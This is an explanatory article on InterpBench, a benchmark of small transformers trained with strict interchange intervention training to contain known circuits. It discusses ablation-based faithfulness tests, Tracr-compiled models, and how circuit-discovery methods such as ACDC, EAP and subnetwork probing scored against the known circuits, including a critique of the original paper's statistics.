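# Rohan Gupta and InterpBench: testing circuit-discovery methods on transformers with known circuits

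## Who is Rohan Gupta, and what problem was InterpBench meant to solve?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out what algorithm a trained neural network runs by examining its internal parts. They often report finding a "circuit", a subset of the network's parts and the connections between them that carries out a particular task. InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers (the type of network behind modern language models) whose circuits are known in advance, because its makers trained each network to contain one. Researchers can run a circuit-finding method on these networks and compare the circuit it finds with the known one.

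*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of transformers with known circuits and the method used to train them. It appeared in the NeurIPS 2024 datasets and benchmarks track, with Rohan Gupta as the first of four authors. The work began in MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors. Gupta and Thomas Kwa were fellows in the winter 2023-24 cohort, mentored by Adrià Garriga-Alonso of the research organisation FAR AI. Gupta's own page about InterpBench recalls having never done research before, and lists Iván Arcuschin, of the University of Buenos Aires, as an equal contributor.

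Garriga-Alonso proposed the project, advised on it throughout and did the final editing. Kwa wrote the first code for Interchange Intervention Training (IIT), the existing technique the team started from. Gupta implemented the stricter version, SIIT, which the team used to put known circuits into networks. Gupta also ran the evaluation experiments and set up the one task that came from a real language model. Arcuschin set up the other tasks, did the statistical tests and wrote the first draft. Garriga-Alonso had previously co-authored the 2023 paper on ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), one of the methods that InterpBench later tested.

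Gupta later co-authored the 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which includes one model trained the way InterpBench's models were. Gupta and Erik Jenner have since studied monitors that read a language model's internal activations. Gupta later judged InterpBench to be elegant but not useful.

### A circuit in GPT-2 small

The most studied circuit in any language model belongs to GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how this model finishes a line like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called Indirect Object Identification (IOI). Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small gave a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*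 (2026) still uses IOI as its test case, partly because the answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP block. An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another, while an MLP block transforms the information at a single position. These 156 heads and blocks are the nodes. Each node reads from a running total called the residual stream and adds its output to it, so later nodes can use the output of earlier ones. Each connection from an earlier node to a later one is an edge.

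A simple way to solve the task is to collect the names so far, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found groups of heads that roughly match these steps. Duplicate token heads, active at the second "John", detect that the name has occurred before and where. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to "John". The name mover heads then copy "Mary" to the output. Including supporting groups, the full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

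Researchers usually check a claim like this with ablation. They run the model but replace a node's activation (the numbers it outputs on that input) with values that lack the information in question. Zero ablation uses zeros. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later nodes rely on a node's average output as a kind of constant. Mean ablation uses the node's average activation over a set of inputs. For IOI, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which removes the information about which name the node represented but keeps the information that it represented a name. Resample ablation, also called an interchange intervention, uses the node's activation from one other input, such as a sentence about Gary, Nora and Naomi.

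Such experiments usually measure faithfulness. A logit is the raw score a model gives a candidate next token. F(M) is the average difference between the logits of the right and the wrong name when the full model M runs, and F(C) is the same difference when only the circuit C is left intact. Wang and colleagues measured F(M) at 3.56 and the shortfall |F(M) − F(C)| at 0.46, so their circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. They ablated only attention heads and left every MLP block running.

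### Why a causal test needs an answer key

A circuit can get a high score of this kind and still be a wrong or partial account of the model. Suppose a network runs two identical circuits in parallel and succeeds if either of them does. Each circuit is perfectly faithful alone, but a researcher who reports only one has missed half the mechanism. Something similar happens in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named backup name movers, took over.

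They therefore added a completeness test, which removes the same set of nodes K from the circuit and from the full model and checks whether the two still perform alike. Formally, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every K inside the circuit. It was small for sets chosen at random and for whole classes of heads. But a greedy search, which built up K one node at a time to make the gap as large as possible, found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole logit difference. Measuring faithfulness had not revealed this problem. Their circuit did not even score better on faithfulness than a cruder one that left out the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer, and that fell only 0.1 short of the full model.

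A circuit can also match the full model well on average but fail on particular inputs. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Niels uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the inputs on which a circuit's output differs most from the full model's. They found that the IOI circuit could fail badly on ordinary sentences from the task it was supposed to explain. Some of the worst cases had a romantic setting, which the three-step procedure gives no reason to expect.

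Faithfulness scores also depend on how the ablation is done. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, listed six decisions that go into such a test, including whether to ablate nodes or edges, what to replace them with, and at which positions in the text. They compared seven well-known works and found that no two had made the same choices. For example, researchers can run the model on the normal sentence and corrupt everything outside the circuit, so that information about the names reaches the output only through the circuit. They can also run it on a corrupted sentence and restore the circuit's nodes to their normal values, but then that information can also travel along edges outside the circuit. Researchers have reported both as faithfulness. Miller and colleagues found that small variations like this often changed the scores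 a great deal, and concluded that a published score reflects the experimenter's method as well as the circuit.

Even with the method fixed, a comparison of circuit sizes can depend on how faithful researchers require the circuits to be. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares IOI circuits in an ordinary model and an adversarially trained one, each with 32,491 edges to choose from. The two circuits are the same size at a threshold of 85% faithfulness, but at 90% and 95% the adversarially trained model's circuit has substantially fewer edges.

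Gupta and colleagues based their case for InterpBench on this disagreement. A protocol for checking circuits is valid if, in practice, it accepts true circuits and rejects false ones. Testing this requires some circuits already known to be true, and nobody has them for the models that people care about. This lack is more serious for automatic circuit discovery, because these methods search for whichever subset of the network scores best, and any flaw in the score affects which circuit they find.

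Earlier work had often used circuits found by hand as the answer key, especially the IOI circuit. Gupta and colleagues tested how reliable that circuit is as an answer key. On 10,000 IOI sentences, they replaced the activation of one node at a time with its value on another sentence and counted how often the output changed. On average, it changed in 2.8% of trials for nodes inside the published circuit and 0.9% for nodes outside it. The inside average was higher, as expected, but some outside nodes had larger effects than some inside ones. For a quarter of the inside nodes, the output changed in about 0.8% of trials or fewer, which was also the median for outside nodes.

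They left one node out of the comparison, the MLP block in the first layer. Its effect was 0.999, meaning that replacing its activation changed the output almost every time. Wang and colleagues had reported in an appendix that knocking out this block reversed the sign of the logit difference, but they had confined their circuit to attention heads. The reference circuit in the ACDC paper also excluded the block, so a discovery method that included it would presumably score lower.

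This evidence against the published circuit is weaker than it may look, because ablating one node at a time understates the importance of any node that has a backup. Gupta and colleagues themselves suggest that redundancy may explain the low scores inside the circuit. But redundancy still makes the circuit hard to use as an answer key, since it is unclear which of the redundant nodes a method should report. Miller and colleagues raise a deeper problem. They argue that the ablation helps define the task a circuit has to perform, so different ablations have different best circuits. If they are right, a naturally trained model may have no single correct circuit, and researchers who want one have to build it into the model.

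### Compiled models and their faults

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) had already introduced *Tracr*, a compiler that turns human-readable programs into the weights of transformers whose circuits are known in advance. They compared interpretability research without such models to developing a microscope with no familiar object to point it at.

The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. RASP has no loop that steps along a sequence. Like a transformer, it processes all the elements in parallel (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024, *TracrBench*). An operation on each element separately becomes an MLP block, and an operation that selects certain positions and averages their values becomes an attention head.

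One example program in *Tracr* computes, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. The program has three lines. The first marks each token 1 if it is an x and 0 otherwise; the second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones; and the third averages the marks over the selection. For the input x, a, c, x, the result is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr translates the marking step into an MLP block and the select-and-average step into an attention head, and the model's two other layers do nothing. The circuit is known in advance because the compiler determines where each piece goes. InterpBench takes 85 of its 86 circuits from Tracr programs. Of those, 59 come from TracrBench, a set of programs that Thurnherr and Scheurer generated with GPT-4.

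Gupta and colleagues object to testing discovery methods on the compiled models themselves because these look very little like networks that have learned from data. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they use only a small part of their activations for the task. They also show no superposition, the overlapping storage by which a trained network can represent more features than it has dimensions. Tracr gives every variable its own part of the residual stream and reserves it through all the layers, even if the program needs the variable only once. The attention is unnatural too, because a compiled head divides it evenly among the selected tokens and gives almost none to the rest. Tracr-style compilation is still used despite these problems, for example in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026).

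A discovery method relies on assumptions about what circuits look like, and its designers adjust those assumptions using whatever test they have. If the test models' weights are mostly zeros, a method can do well by exploiting the zeros, and being suited to real networks may not improve its score. Lindner and colleagues had already advised treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement, and added that some methods might depend on features of real models that compiled ones lack.

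They had also tried to make their models more realistic by training a single matrix to compress the residual stream. On the letter-counting program, this reduced the stream from 14 dimensions to 6 with no loss of performance. On a program that sorts numbers, the compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the outputs of its layers had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original, where 1 would mean a match in direction. It had apparently begun to store each token's target position as a single number, while the compiled model used a separate dimension for every possible position. The compressed model was more natural but no longer followed its program exactly, so the compiler's labels didn't reliably describe how it worked. Gupta and colleagues add that this kind of compression doesn't change the model's structure, so components that were entirely zero stay in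 it. They instead started with an ordinary transformer with random weights and used SIIT to train it to implement the compiled circuit.

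## How does strict interchange intervention training put a known circuit into a transformer?

In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced Interchange Intervention Training (IIT), a way to make a network follow a chosen procedure. They hoped that such networks would generalise better and be easier to interpret. The procedure, called the high-level model, is written as a few variables and a rule for computing each one from those before it. The network to be trained is the low-level model. An alignment pairs each high-level variable with the part of the network that should come to hold its value.

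Training applies the same interchange intervention to both models. It takes two inputs, a base b and a source s, and picks a high-level variable V. Each model first runs on the source. Then each runs on the base, but with V, or the part of the network aligned with V, set to the value it had on the source. If that part of the network really does V's job, the two outputs should agree. The loss measures how far apart they are:

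IIT loss = Loss( IntInv(H, b, s, V), IntInv(N, b, s, Π(V)) )

Here H is the high-level model, N is the network, Π(V) is the part of the network aligned with V, and IntInv gives a model's output after the swap. Training sums this loss over many pairs of inputs and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total. The swapped-in activation comes from the source run, so the error signal passes back through both runs.

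A network can give the right output on every input without following the intended procedure. Geiger and colleagues show this with a tiny network for logical "and". Their high-level model stores each of the two inputs in its own variable and outputs true if both are true. The network codes true as 1 and false as 0. Its first hidden unit computes 0.45x + 0.05y, its second computes 0.05x + 0.5y, and it outputs true if their sum is more than 1, which is correct for all four inputs. Now suppose the base is (false, true), the source is (true, false), and the first variable and first hidden unit take their values from the source. The high-level model then holds two trues and outputs true, while the network adds 0.45 to 0.5 and outputs false. The two models agreed on 81.25% of all such swaps, and a single training update raised this to 100%.

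IIT also worked on harder problems. In one image task, a handwritten digit determines which of three other digits is the answer. On combinations of digits absent from the training data, an ordinarily trained network scored 0% and one trained with IIT scored 93.9%.

### Nodes that IIT never swaps

IIT only swaps parts of the network that the alignment assigns to a variable. This is not enough for a benchmark, because nodes outside the circuit can still influence the output. A discovery method that reports those nodes is right about the network, but the benchmark counts them as errors.

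Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a high-level model that computes 3x + 2 and a network of three nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Suppose the network outputs a + u + v, where the circuit node computes a = 3x + 2 and the other two nodes compute u = x and v = −x, which cancel out. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 4, swapping a gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, which matches the high-level model's 3 × 4 + 2 = 14. The outputs match for every pair of inputs, so the IIT loss is zero. But swapping u gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, where the correct output is 5. This squared error of 9 isn't included in the IIT loss because IIT never swaps u.

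Gupta recalls telling Garriga-Alonso early on that the models would be "leaky" in this way, and not being believed. Part of the reason was that Geiger and colleagues had a proof that zero IIT loss makes the high-level model a "constructive" abstraction of the network, a term from Beckers and Halpern's *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018). Gupta later disputed this result, with a formal counterexample that Gupta had the AI model Claude write out.

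Constructive abstraction sorts the low-level variables into groups, one for each high-level variable, plus a group of leftovers. The two models must agree under every low-level intervention that has a high-level counterpart. The counterpart depends on which high-level states remain possible after the intervention. Fixing a leftover variable rules out none of them, so its counterpart is no intervention at all, and the high-level outcome must stay the same. In the example above, fixing u at 4 moves the output from 5 to 8, so 3x + 2 is not a constructive abstraction of that network.

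Beckers and Halpern use similar reasoning in a case from physics. Their low-level model has an object's velocity, height and mass, and their high-level model has its kinetic and potential energy. Fixing only the mass still leaves every combination of energies possible, so the corresponding high-level intervention is to do nothing. But fixing the mass changes the energies, so they conclude that the high-level model fails the strong form of abstraction, which constructive abstraction requires.

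Gupta is right about the wording, though the proof is sound. Geiger and colleagues describe constructive abstraction as a relation in which aligned interventions have the same effect on both models, and their appendix proves that agreement. Beckers and Halpern's definition is stricter because it also covers the unaligned variables. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a later formal treatment, groups these as "forgotten" variables. A network whose output changes with a forgotten variable fails to meet its definition too.

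### Adding a loss for the outside nodes

Gupta's remedy was to swap the outside nodes as well and penalise any change in the output. Strict Interchange Intervention Training (SIIT) therefore has three losses. In its original form, each training step takes a base input and a source input and updates the network's weights three times:

1. For the IIT loss, it picks a random circuit node, makes the same swap in both models and compares their outputs.
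2. For the strictness loss, it picks a random node outside the circuit, swaps that node in the network alone and compares the output with the correct answer for the base input.
3. For the behaviour loss, it runs the network on the base input with no swap and compares the output with the correct answer.

In the 3x + 2 example, the second step would sometimes swap u and produce the error of 9. Training would then push the network to stop relying on u. The behaviour loss, which Geiger and colleagues had already proposed, keeps the network accurate without interventions.

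Gupta and colleagues gave the IIT and behaviour losses a weight of 1 and the strictness loss a weight between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task. In a test on four tasks, a strictness weight of 0.5 worked best on average. Lower weights left nodes outside the circuit with more influence, and higher ones made the circuit nodes match the high-level model less well. Training continued until the network passed 100% of both kinds of swap on validation data.

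A node outside the circuit can satisfy the strictness loss without outputting zero. If it outputs the same thing on every input, swapping in its output from another input changes nothing, and the rest of the network may come to depend on that constant. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this. A node could also be constant on the task's inputs but vary on others.

Gupta also describes trying more direct methods, such as freezing the weights outside the circuit or stopping gradients from flowing there. None worked as well as the strictness loss. Gupta suspects that the frozen nodes kept adding noise to the dimensions the circuit needed, because the networks started from random weights and had very small residual streams. The strictness loss greatly shrank the output of some nodes outside the circuit.

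The team changed the method for 69 models added after their main evaluation. The changes came from *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, in which Evan Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024) trained several circuits into one network. Anders was concerned that each of the three separate updates moved toward the minimum of a different loss. Summing the losses and updating once had given worse results, but Anders found that it worked if the optimiser gave less weight to past gradients.

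The other change was to swap each outside node with 50% probability, so a single step may swap several. Anders suspected that under the original method, outside nodes could act as backups for each other. For instance, two of them might duplicate a circuit node's computation, and a later MLP block might ignore whichever copy appeared wrong.

A variation on the earlier example shows that swapping one node at a time can miss an effect that appears only when two are swapped together. Suppose u and v each hold a copy of x, and the network outputs a + (u − x)(v − x). If x is 1 in the base input and 4 in the source input, swapping either copy alone leaves the output at 5, because the other bracket is still zero. Swapping both adds 3 × 3 = 9. With two outside nodes, the new rule swaps both a quarter of the time and still swaps exactly one half the time.

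### The models in the benchmark

For the 85 models based on Tracr programs, the compiled transformer is the high-level model. Each of its nodes maps to a node of the same type in the same layer of the new network. Compiled models usually have only one or two heads per layer. Gupta and colleagues gave the new networks up to four per layer, so that some heads would be outside the circuit, and chose the circuit's heads at random.

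The programs do simple tasks, such as removing consecutive duplicates from a sequence, cubing each number in a list, or checking whether each number is prime. Some work on text, labeling words as rare, common or frequent, or flagging spam by keyword. The team used a main set of 16 models in their evaluation. The 69 later models include all those based on TracrBench, and many of them fall slightly short of a perfect score. For example, the model that counts how often each token occurs passes 99.6% of the strictness swaps.

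The remaining model performs the IOI task with a simplified version of GPT-2 small's circuit that keeps only the duplicate token, S-inhibition and name mover steps. The network has six layers with four heads each. Each step maps to an entire layer, so the known circuit doesn't identify individual heads and is coarser than those for the Tracr models.

Training usually took between one and eight hours on a single GPU, but *MIB* (2025) reports 70 hours, on a more powerful GPU, for an IOI model of the same size. Training doesn't always succeed. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, tried 30 more TracrBench programs and kept only eight. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* uses the method to put the same compiled algorithm into different architectures, with two to six layers and two to eight heads.

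### Do the networks use only their circuits?

Gupta and colleagues first swapped nodes one at a time and counted how often the output changed, as they had with the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. For tasks with a numerical answer, they counted any difference of 0.05 or more as a change. They also trained comparison models without the strictness loss. In those models, nodes outside the circuit often had large effects, so the gap Gupta had noticed was a problem in practice as well as in theory.

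With the strictness loss on, nodes outside the circuit had almost no effect. The largest effect in any of the 16 main models was 0.09, meaning that the output changed in 9% of trials, and in most of the models the largest was 0.00. In the IOI model it was 0.001. Most circuit nodes had large effects, often 1.00. But in case 8, a benchmark task whose program returns its input unchanged, at least one circuit node had an effect of 0.00. IIT allows this if the matching node in the compiled model also has no effect, so the benchmark's known circuit can include a node that the output doesn't depend on.

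Mean ablation of single nodes gave similar results for outside nodes, again with a maximum of 0.09, which is a useful check because the networks had trained only on swaps. Zero ablation gave different results. In case 4, which compares the fractions of opening and closing brackets so far, zeroing the median outside node changed the output 75% of the time. In case 20, the spam detector, zeroing a circuit node changed nothing, while zeroing one of the outside nodes changed 10% of outputs.

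Gupta and colleagues grant that this "may indicate that InterpBench circuits are not entirely true", but note that researchers widely regard zero ablation as unreliable. One fairly harmless explanation is that the strictness loss allows an outside node to contribute a constant, which zeroing removes. In support of this, most of the outside nodes with large effects under zero ablation had small outputs that hardly varied. The team did not explain the few that didn't fit this pattern.

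In the harder test, Gupta and colleagues mean-ablated every node outside the circuit at once. If the circuit alone computes the answers, the network should still get them right. The table shows five of the 16 main models. The middle columns give the largest effect of any single outside node, and the last column gives the accuracy with all of them ablated.

| Task | One node, swapped | One node, zeroed | Accuracy with all mean-ablated |
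|---|---|---|---|
| Case 3: fraction of tokens so far that are x | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0% |
| Case 4: opening minus closing brackets | 0.00 | 1.00 | 52.5% |
| Case 8: return the input unchanged | 0.01 | 0.00 | 63.2% |
| Case 20: detect spam keywords | 0.00 | 0.10 | 100% |
| Case 36: classify emojis by sentiment | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |

Gupta and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to the strict tolerance on numerical tasks (cases 3 and 4 in the main set). The tolerance explains little in case 3, where the correct answer is a fraction between 0 and 1 and most outputs were off by 0.1 to 0.5. Only 28.9% came within 0.1 of the original output, and 84.1% within 0.25.

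Their other explanation, which may well contribute, is that ablating many nodes together can push a network's activations beyond their normal range. But if the outputs of the nodes outside the circuit were constant on the task's inputs, replacing them with their averages would change nothing, as long as the averages were taken separately at each position in the sequence. So in the models that did badly, those outputs probably still vary with the input. Case 8 is the clearest example, because ablating any one outside node had hardly any effect, yet ablating them all made more than a third of the answers wrong. The backup behaviour that Anders suspected would produce this pattern.

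There is good evidence that the circuit nodes in the 16 main models do the same job as their counterparts in the compiled program, and that no node outside the circuit matters much by itself. But in some of these models, the circuit alone apparently doesn't produce the answer.

The later models may be better in this respect. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested ten InterpBench circuits, all from the 69 added models. When they replaced everything outside the circuit at once with activations from other inputs, the circuits still gave the same answer as the full model 97.3% to 100% of the time. We would expect this if swapping several outside nodes together during training had worked. But the comparison with the earlier test isn't clean, because Geng and colleagues used resample ablation instead of mean ablation and chose only classification tasks.

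Their results also give a reason to be cautious about faithfulness scores computed with zero ablation. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size and measured how often the circuit that reproduced the model's answers less well got the better score. For case 93, which swaps neighbouring elements of a list, they compared the known circuit with altered versions of it. The worse circuit got the better score in 1.1% of pairs under resampling and in 71.7% under zero ablation.

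The known circuit's edges are less certain than its nodes, because SIIT swaps whole nodes rather than single connections and so tests the edges only indirectly. Geng and colleagues found that keeping just the listed edges could lose some of what the circuit nodes contribute. To reproduce the circuit's behaviour, they had to keep every outgoing edge of each circuit node. SIIT also leaves the inside of each attention head unconstrained, so the known circuit can't be used to identify which part of a head performs the computation.

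### How closely the models resemble ordinary ones

Gupta and colleagues trained new networks because compiled ones look artificial. They therefore compared SIIT models with "natural" ones, which had the same architecture but learned the task by ordinary training. For these comparisons, they also trained SIIT and IIT models with the same architecture as the compiled transformer.

In case 3, the KL divergence between each model's weight distribution and the natural model's was 0.16 for SIIT, 0.12 for IIT and 6.87 for Tracr, where zero means the distributions are identical. This confirms that SIIT avoids the many zero weights in compiled models, but it is a weak test of realism because it covers only one task and ignores where each weight sits in the network. Two networks could have identical weight distributions and still compute different things.

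The second comparison is closer to the benchmark's purpose. The team ran ACDC on each kind of model at a range of thresholds, mean-ablated the nodes it rejected and recorded the remaining accuracy. They then measured how closely these accuracies correlated with those of the natural models. The average correlation over five tasks was 0.80 for SIIT, 0.86 for IIT and 0.57 for Tracr. Under circuit discovery, then, SIIT models behave more like ordinary networks than compiled models do. IIT models came out slightly more natural on both measures, perhaps because the nodes outside their circuits are free to take part in the computation, as in an ordinary network. Gupta and colleagues considered the difference between SIIT and IIT too small to support a firm claim.

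## Which circuit-discovery methods found the known circuits?

Gupta and colleagues ran five circuit-discovery methods on their 16 main models and compared the edges each method found with those in the known circuits. ACDC clearly outperformed two of the other four methods, plain Edge Attribution Patching (EAP) and Subnetwork Probing on nodes. Its lead over the remaining two was much less certain, and later studies of known circuits have changed parts of the ranking.

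### How the methods score edges

ACDC starts with the whole network and tests edges one at a time, working backwards from the output. At each edge, it replaces the signal from the earlier node with the signal from a corrupted input and measures how much the output changes. If the change is below a set threshold, ACDC deletes the edge. The next test runs on the reduced network, so the result for one edge can depend on which edges ACDC has already deleted. The remaining edges form the circuit. ACDC runs the model once for every edge it considers, so it needs much more compute than EAP, as Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) note in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*.

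Subnetwork Probing (SP) gives each node a mask value between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the node's normal activation gets through. Gradient descent adjusts all the values at once to preserve the model's output, while a penalty pushes them toward zero. The nodes that keep a high value make up the circuit. The edge version does the same with a mask value for each edge.

EAP estimates the effect of corrupting an edge without actually doing it. For an edge from node u to node v, the score is:

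score(u → v) = (a_u − a′_u) · ∂m/∂a_v

Here a_u is u's output on the normal input, a′_u is its output on the corrupted input, and ∂m/∂a_v is the slope of the performance measure m with respect to v's input. One backward pass gives the slopes for every edge, so EAP is very fast.

The estimate fails when the slope at the normal input doesn't predict what happens further away. Suppose m = min(a, 1), where a is v's input, and corrupting the edge takes a from 2 to 0. The true effect is large, since m falls from 1 to 0. But the slope of m at a = 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of 2 × 0 = 0.

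EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the slope over several points between the normal and corrupted values. In the example, the slope is 0 for half the way and 1 for the other half, so the average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the true effect. One version blends the internal activations of the two runs, one layer at a time. Another version, which takes less compute, blends only the inputs and runs the network on the result.

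### Marking the methods against the known circuits

Each method has a setting that controls how many edges it keeps. For ACDC and both EAP methods it is a threshold, and for SP it is the strength of the penalty. Gupta and colleagues varied this setting and measured the share of true edges (those in the known circuit) and the share of false edges that each resulting circuit included. Plotting the first share against the second gives a ROC curve. The area under this curve, or AUROC, is the chance that a method scores a random true edge above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

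An attention head's query and key determine which positions it reads from, and its value determines what it copies. The methods treat these as three separate nodes, but the known circuit lists only whole heads. Gupta and colleagues therefore counted a head as found if a method found any of its three parts, so a method was not penalized for picking the wrong part of the right head.

Node SP doesn't score edges, so Gupta and colleagues counted an edge as found if both its nodes were in the circuit. This extra conversion puts node SP at a disadvantage, because it can't leave out an unused edge between two nodes that belong to the circuit.

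Circuits seem harder to find in the SIIT models than in the ones compiled with Tracr. ACDC's edge AUROC was at least as high on the Tracr version as on the SIIT version in all but five tasks.

### ACDC's lead in 2024

The table compares ACDC with each other method. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. The effect size is the probability that ACDC's AUROC on a randomly chosen model is higher than the other method's AUROC on another randomly chosen model, with ties counting half, so 0.5 means no difference. The last column is calculated from the effect size, as explained below.

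| ACDC against | Reported p-value | Effect size | p-value implied by an unpaired test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP on nodes | 0.0004 | 0.742 | 0.02 |
| SP on edges | 0.028 | 0.541 | 0.69 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 | 0.00008 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 | 0.60 |

Gupta and colleagues concluded that ACDC was significantly better than both forms of SP and than plain EAP, and that EAP-IG was as good as ACDC on these tasks. The result is solid for plain EAP but not for edge SP. The effect size for edge SP is 0.541, which is negligible on their scale, where small effects start at 0.56 and large ones at 0.71. They also made ten pairwise comparisons, which raises the chance that at least one looks significant by luck. The Bonferroni correction, a strict but common remedy, divides the usual cut-off of 0.05 by ten, and the p-value for edge SP is well above the resulting 0.005.

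The results don't establish the claim that EAP-IG equals ACDC. A p-value of 0.099 means that testing 16 models did not provide enough evidence of a difference. To show that the methods were equally good, Gupta and colleagues would have had to rule out any difference large enough to matter.

The p-values don't match the test that Gupta and colleagues name, the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney U-test. This test treats the two sets of scores as unrelated groups, and its p-value depends almost entirely on the effect size. With 16 models in each group, an effect size of 0.541 gives U = 0.541 × 256 ≈ 138.5. If the methods were equal, U would average 128 with a standard deviation of about 26.5. The observed value is 0.4 standard deviations above that average, so p should be about 0.69, but the reported value is 0.028.

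They probably used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two methods' scores on each model separately. With 16 models and no ties, the test's exact p-values are multiples of 1/65,536, and five of the ten reported p-values match such multiples to the six decimal places given. The test would be a reasonable choice, since every method ran on the same models. It would also explain why edge SP has a fairly low p-value but a negligible effect size. ACDC may have scored slightly higher than edge SP on most models, while both methods' scores varied far more between models.

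ACDC does much better than node SP on both measures, though some of the difference may come from the rule for converting nodes to edges. The 2023 ACDC paper, which mostly used circuits that researchers had identified by hand, found the two methods about equally good. Gupta and colleagues present their clearer result as a benefit of having known circuits.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that plain EAP and SP did worse because the gradients in SIIT models are very small, possibly because training continued until the models had perfect scores. This is plausible for EAP on the classification tasks, because they measured performance there with cross-entropy loss, whose gradient approaches zero as a model becomes certain of the right answer. But shrinking every gradient by the same factor would not change the order of the edges or the AUROC, so the gradients must also be misleading about which edges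 matter, as on the flat part of the earlier example. EAP-IG also uses gradients from beyond that flat part, which may be why it did well. The explanation fits SP less well, since its edge version also learns from gradients and was nearly level with ACDC.

Every method except plain EAP beat ACDC on case 33, which checks whether each token has an odd or even number of letters. Gupta and colleagues did not investigate why.

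### A known circuit in MIB

The *MIB* team trained a new IOI model with SIIT and used it alongside four ordinary language models. They did not test ACDC or SP, so their results can't directly confirm the 2024 ranking. But they tested several versions of EAP and some methods that Gupta and colleagues had not tested.

One of these was Uniform Gradient Sampling (UGS), which learns a mask over edges, much as edge SP does. Another was Information Flow Routes (IFR), which scores an edge by how closely the earlier node's output resembles the later node's input. IFR doesn't intervene on the model, so it isn't a causal method. The team also tried exact edge patching, which corrupts one edge, records the actual change in performance, and restores the edge before testing the next. EAP is a fast approximation of this.

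For the ordinary models, the team measured faithfulness at ten circuit sizes:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the difference in logits between the right answer and the answer for the corrupted input, N is the full model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. When f(C) is 1, the circuit matches the full model. The team then averaged the distance |1 − f(C)| across circuit sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, so lower is better.

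| Method | AUROC on the known IOI circuit | Distance for IOI in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP, learned ablation values | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| UGS | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| EAP, corrupted input | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| IFR | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 |

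The methods rank very differently in the two columns. Exact edge patching did best on GPT-2 small but worse than random on the known circuit. IFR tied with one version of EAP-IG on the known circuit, but its distance on GPT-2 small was 14 times that version's. The first column comes from a single model, so small gaps in it mean little. For example, random scores got 0.44, though they should average 0.5.

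Exact edge patching also did poorly on one of the larger models, and *MIB* offers two possible reasons for its poor results. The method is so slow that the team ran it on fewer examples. It also tests each edge separately, which can miss what happens when several edges change together. If two edges act as backups for each other, corrupting either alone has no effect, so exact patching gives both a score of zero. ACDC would delete the first edge and then detect that the second had become essential. But *MIB* also notes that UGS, which considers many edges at once, did not rank first either.

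Too few examples would mainly add noise and move the score toward 0.5, so this can't easily explain 0.28. Backups could push the score below 0.5 if true edges scored zero while some false edges had slight effects. The answer key may also lower the score. If it lists whole layers, as the original InterpBench IOI circuit does, it may include heads that do nothing useful, and exact patching would be penalized for correctly scoring their edges near zero.

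The choice of ablation had opposite effects in the two tests. On GPT-2 small, EAP did far better with corrupted inputs than with mean ablation. The *MIB* team expected this because they also used corrupted inputs to measure faithfulness. Scoring against a known circuit involves no ablation, and mean ablation did slightly better on that test.

### Newer methods

The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task invited researchers to improve on the MIB results, and three teams submitted eight circuit-discovery methods (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). One team averaged the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and a mask-learning method initialized with EAP-IG's scores. Another resampled the data and discarded edges whose estimated effect kept changing sign. The third scored complete paths from input to output.

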